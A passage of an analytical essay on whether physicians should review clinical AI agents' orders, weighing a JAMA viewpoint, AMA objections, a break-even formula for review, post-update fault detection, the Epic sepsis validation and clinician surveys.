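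The authors have a substantial financial interest in clinical AI. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. Curai still employs a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, finds the central claim plausible and replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a reason to read the other essays more sceptically too. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents the doctors whose work the viewpoint proposes to hand to software.

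### What the replies establish

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. Neither remark rebuts the evidence on physician review. Patients may do worse with a doctor even if they prefer one, and a physician's corrections can do harm in a task that is only part of medicine.

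Whyte's objections to the studies are stronger. According to TecnoAndroid, he complains that many are simulations, some are not blinded and not all support the thesis. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a paper in *Nature Medicine*, similarly concludes that recent comparisons of physicians and AI mostly rely on invented or written-up cases and do not establish that the systems are safe or effective in real care. Emanuel, who co-wrote the viewpoint, concedes much of this. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, and that a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment was holding back research in those settings.

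Whyte also cites a February 2026 study in which most patients failed to communicate effectively with language models. This is apparently the Oxford study that Emanuel and Baker-Butler criticize in their reply to Wachter. In that study, laypeople who described a case to an AI got much worse diagnoses than the same kind of AI gave when it received a clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing someone else's case. One participant read about the worst headache of a person's life and typed "bad headache", which the person in pain would not have done.

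The objection is fair, but the problem remains. A real patient knows how much his head hurts but may not know that his salt substitute contains potassium, so he won't mention using it unless asked. AMIE's high ratings suggest that AI can learn to ask such questions, but physicians gave those ratings for consultations with actors, who already know which facts belong to the case.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects to what the studies measure. Hospitals have learned from decades of quality improvement that improving a measurable step does not always improve care. His example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which notes and treatment plans improved but patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the viewpoint is wrong.

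Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees with more of the viewpoint than the AMA does. He accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it has a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes make the result worse. He also expects AI to learn to assemble those facts from a messy case. He disagrees about everything else that physicians bring to a consultation and how long patients will keep valuing it.

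The AMA's position also leaves room for change. Its August framework with the Digital Medicine Society says that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Emanuel told Southwick that autonomous systems will inevitably make mistakes and that nobody has settled who will be responsible for them. The practical disagreement is therefore narrower than the headlines suggest, and concerns whether a doctor should be able to change a good system's output before it reaches the patient.

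### A formula for review

A short calculation shows when she should. Let *p* be the share of the agent's drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct drafts that she makes worse. Without review, the error rate is *p*. With review, it is

*p* × (1 − *c*) + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Review therefore reduces errors only when

*p* × *c* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

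Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor catches 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 0.5% of correct ones. Her review then removes as many errors as it adds when about 1.6% of drafts are wrong. The table shows what her review does to 10,000 drafts.

| Agent's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors she corrects | Correct drafts she spoils | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 48 | 398 |
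| 1.6% | 160 | 48 | 49 | 161 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 50 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 50 | 57 |

The last row is the case Emanuel described to Southwick, in which an AI is right 99.9% of the time and a doctor introduces errors while correcting it. Under these assumptions, the doctor makes the error rate almost six times as high. Emanuel's reasoning is sound even if the doctor is careful, because when nearly every draft is correct, nearly every change could do harm.

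The result depends on three numbers that few hospitals have, including the system's error rate. How often doctors disagree with the system doesn't measure that rate, because the doctors may be wrong. In Utah, physicians rejected about 9% of the renewals that the AI proposed, but some of those rejections may have been mistaken. Edits don't always make a draft worse, either. The doctor who changed "tomorrow morning" to "today" did no harm. To tell the system's errors from the doctors', someone has to judge the original draft and the signed version without knowing which is which.

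Even then, the estimates will be rough. If doctors catch 6 of 20 planted errors, the true share they catch could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If they spoil 5 of 1,000 correct drafts, the true share they spoil could be 0.2% to 1.2%. The break-even error rate could then be anywhere from well under 1% to several per cent, so a hospital whose agent errs in 1% of cases might not know whether review helps.

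The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the doctor reviewing the potassium agent's decisions mostly catches late repeat tests and mostly adds needless early ones. If a late test does ten times as much harm on average as an early one, the break-even error rate falls from 1.6% to about 0.17%. Review would then be worthwhile for an agent that is wrong in 1% of cases. For review to be worthwhile for an agent that is wrong in 0.1% of cases, late tests would have to be about 17 times as harmful as early ones.

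Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed a professor of medicine who said that a moderate error rate may be tolerable in outpatient primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct errors, but not in an emergency room, where many decisions are irreversible.

A hospital can also change *f* by redesigning the approval screen. It could let the duty doctor bring a repeat test forward with one click, but ask for a reason or a colleague's agreement before she moves it back by more than a day. She would still catch tests the agent scheduled too late, but find it harder to make other tests late. This seems more promising than either letting the doctor change everything or removing her from the process.

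### Thirty-five patients or 450

The formula treats the error rate as fixed, but software can suddenly get worse. The potassium agent did when a vendor's release shortened its notes, though the language model itself may have been as good as before.

Suppose the agent handles 100 repeat-test cases a day and a new fault affects 5% of them. The fault will have affected 35 patients if the hospital finds it in 7 days, and 450 if finding it takes 90 days.

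An agent that is normally wrong in 0.1% of cases would make about 37 errors a year at this volume. A single 90-day fault would add 450 more. Replacing the model with one that is twice as accurate would prevent about 18 errors a year, while finding the fault in 7 days instead of 90 would spare 415 patients an error. These numbers are illustrative, and a hospital may go years without such a fault. But they show why an accuracy figure from before the fault is a poor guide to the risk afterwards.

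The doctor's signature is one way to detect the fault, provided that someone counts her changes. Another is to have a reviewer read, for example, 10 of the 100 orders each day after they have gone out. If the reviewer recognises every bad order she reads, she has a 95% chance of identifying at least one within 6 days. If she recognises only 30% of them, reaching the same chance takes about 20 days. Because the reviewer doesn't edit the orders, she can't introduce errors into correct ones.

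The viewpoint's evidence therefore counts against letting a doctor rewrite good drafts, but not against a permission that excludes dialysis patients, a decision record, or a sample that someone reads in the evening. None of these three controls lets a person replace a better judgement with a worse one. A permission can still do harm if it excludes patients the agent would have served well, and the hospital should check for that too.

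Controls can also be too strict about updates. Hyperscribe's scores improved mainly when newer models replaced the old ones, so a hospital that used its testing rules to refuse every update might keep an agent that is worse for patients.

### The sepsis score that worked less well in Michigan

The viewpoint's claim about review applies only where the AI is reliably better than the doctors. A hospital can't establish that from a vendor's figures, as the history of Epic's sepsis score shows.

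Hundreds of American hospitals had access to the score before there was much independent evidence about it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test of a model by people who did not build it, using patients it had not learned from. They compared the score with what happened in about 38,000 hospital stays. A common measure is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the score missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

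The researchers could discover this only because the hospital had kept both the scores and the patients' outcomes in a form that let them match the two. Without those records, doctors could have challenged the vendor's figure only by saying that the alerts annoyed them. The study took place at one academic centre, and a different definition of sepsis would have changed the results somewhat. It also tested an older kind of model than the ones in the *JAMA* viewpoint.

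Newer models haven't removed the need for local records. The potassium agent's accuracy depends on how often the laboratory damages samples, how complete the drug lists are and how many patients have kidney disease. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time at a hospital with careful records may be right much less often at one where half the prescriptions come from outside the hospital. There, a doctor who knows the drug lists are poor might still improve on the agent's drafts.

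The records would also help the viewpoint's case. If an agent is better than the duty doctors, the hospital's own decision records and the repeat-test results are the most convincing way to show it.

### What clinicians ask for

In a survey published in March, the American Medical Association (2026) found that 81% of physicians use AI at work, up from 38% in 2023. Asked what would encourage wider adoption, 88% called robust validation of safety and efficacy important, and 86% said the same of data privacy. Clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions physicians wanted, and 85% wanted a say in decisions to adopt AI. The AMA's announcement gives no sample size or response rate. The most common uses were summarising research and documenting care, so most of these physicians were probably not thinking of software that places orders.

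These answers are hard to sort into performance and control. Physicians who ask for validation want proof that the system works, while privacy concerns what it may keep and liability concerns who is responsible for it. They evidently want all of these, but a survey that asks about each separately can't show which they would give up for another.

The survey also found that 88% were concerned about loss of skill, particularly among doctors with ten years or less in practice. The viewpoint instead cites this concern as a reason to end review. A doctor who loses skill catches fewer errors and may introduce errors into more correct drafts, so her review becomes less useful every year. But a hospital that ends review loses the skill sooner. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down. The hospital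 using the potassium agent could keep that ability by having doctors handle the results themselves one day a month.

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI agents between November 2025 and February 2026. Both groups expected to remain responsible for work they had handed to software. One nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by the AI would not go to the AI about it: "They're going to come to us, obviously."

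They wanted to know what the system had done and why, to be able to disagree with it, and to have clear limits on what it may do alone. They were more willing to delegate scheduling and paperwork than decisions that involve risk. But they also expected checking the system to become a job of its own. One physician predicted that the time saved on routine tasks would be spent verifying what the software had done. Reviewing each of the potassium agent's 400 daily actions for 15 seconds would take 100 minutes a day.

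The participants volunteered, and the researchers defined agentic AI for them before asking about it. Most answers describe what people expect rather than what they have experienced. They are good evidence of what staff will demand when a hospital introduces an agent, but weak evidence of what would make the agent safe.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025. Most were researchers, developers or executives, and only a few described themselves mainly as clinicians who use AI. Some participants recruited others, which tends to bring in people with similar views. The paper is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed.

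Nearly all the participants said that current clinical systems need constant human oversight. The paper's conclusion that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care goes too far, because software for detecting diabetic eye disease had already reached a diagnosis by itself in primary care. The conclusion is probably true of the language-model systems these participants worked with in 2025. Several also doubted that anyone knows how to evaluate an agent. One professor said of the field that "we don't know what are the metrics that matter" yet. Another participant thought that checking output was probably a bigger bottleneck than producing it, which fits what the German nurses expected.

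Both studies therefore support traceability and clear limits as conditions for staff to accept an agent. Neither measured whether those controls prevent harm.

### Comparing patients with and without a signature

Finding out how a control affects patients requires comparing the same agent with and without it. The experiments behind the viewpoint come closest, because they compare an AI working alone with a person and an AI working together, but they concern only human involvement. The Kenyan trial tested the tool itself rather than a control on it. None of this research shows whether an expiry date on memory, a narrower permission or a fuller decision record changes what happens to patients.

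The potassium agent's hospital could run such a comparison to test the effect of the doctor's signature. If it had already tested the agent's narrowest order, a repeat test the next morning for an outpatient whose potassium is below 6.0, it could use that order. Software would randomly assign half of the new orders to wait for the duty doctor, who could change them, and send the other half straight to the laboratory. A doctor would check all of the second group the same evening. Both groups would have the same permission, memory limits and records, so any difference between them should come from the signature.

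The hospital would then count patients who reached the emergency department with a dangerous potassium level. If such visits followed 2 in 1,000 orders in one group and 1 in 1,000 in the other, the hospital would need about 47,000 orders to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 orders a day, that would take almost 16 months, and the vendor will probably change the model in that time. Several hospitals using the same version could together finish in a few months.

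Measuring the time from the first result to the repeat blood draw would give an answer much sooner. Ranji's warning applies here, since faster testing doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. The link between testing speed and health is fairly direct in this case, because a late test is the main way the agent can hurt someone. The hospital should still count emergency visits and patients who came in for a test they didn't need.

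If the unsigned orders turned out to be safer, the hospital would have good reason to stop requiring signatures on that kind of order. It would need to keep the evening checks longer, because the trial couldn't show how the agent would behave after its next update.
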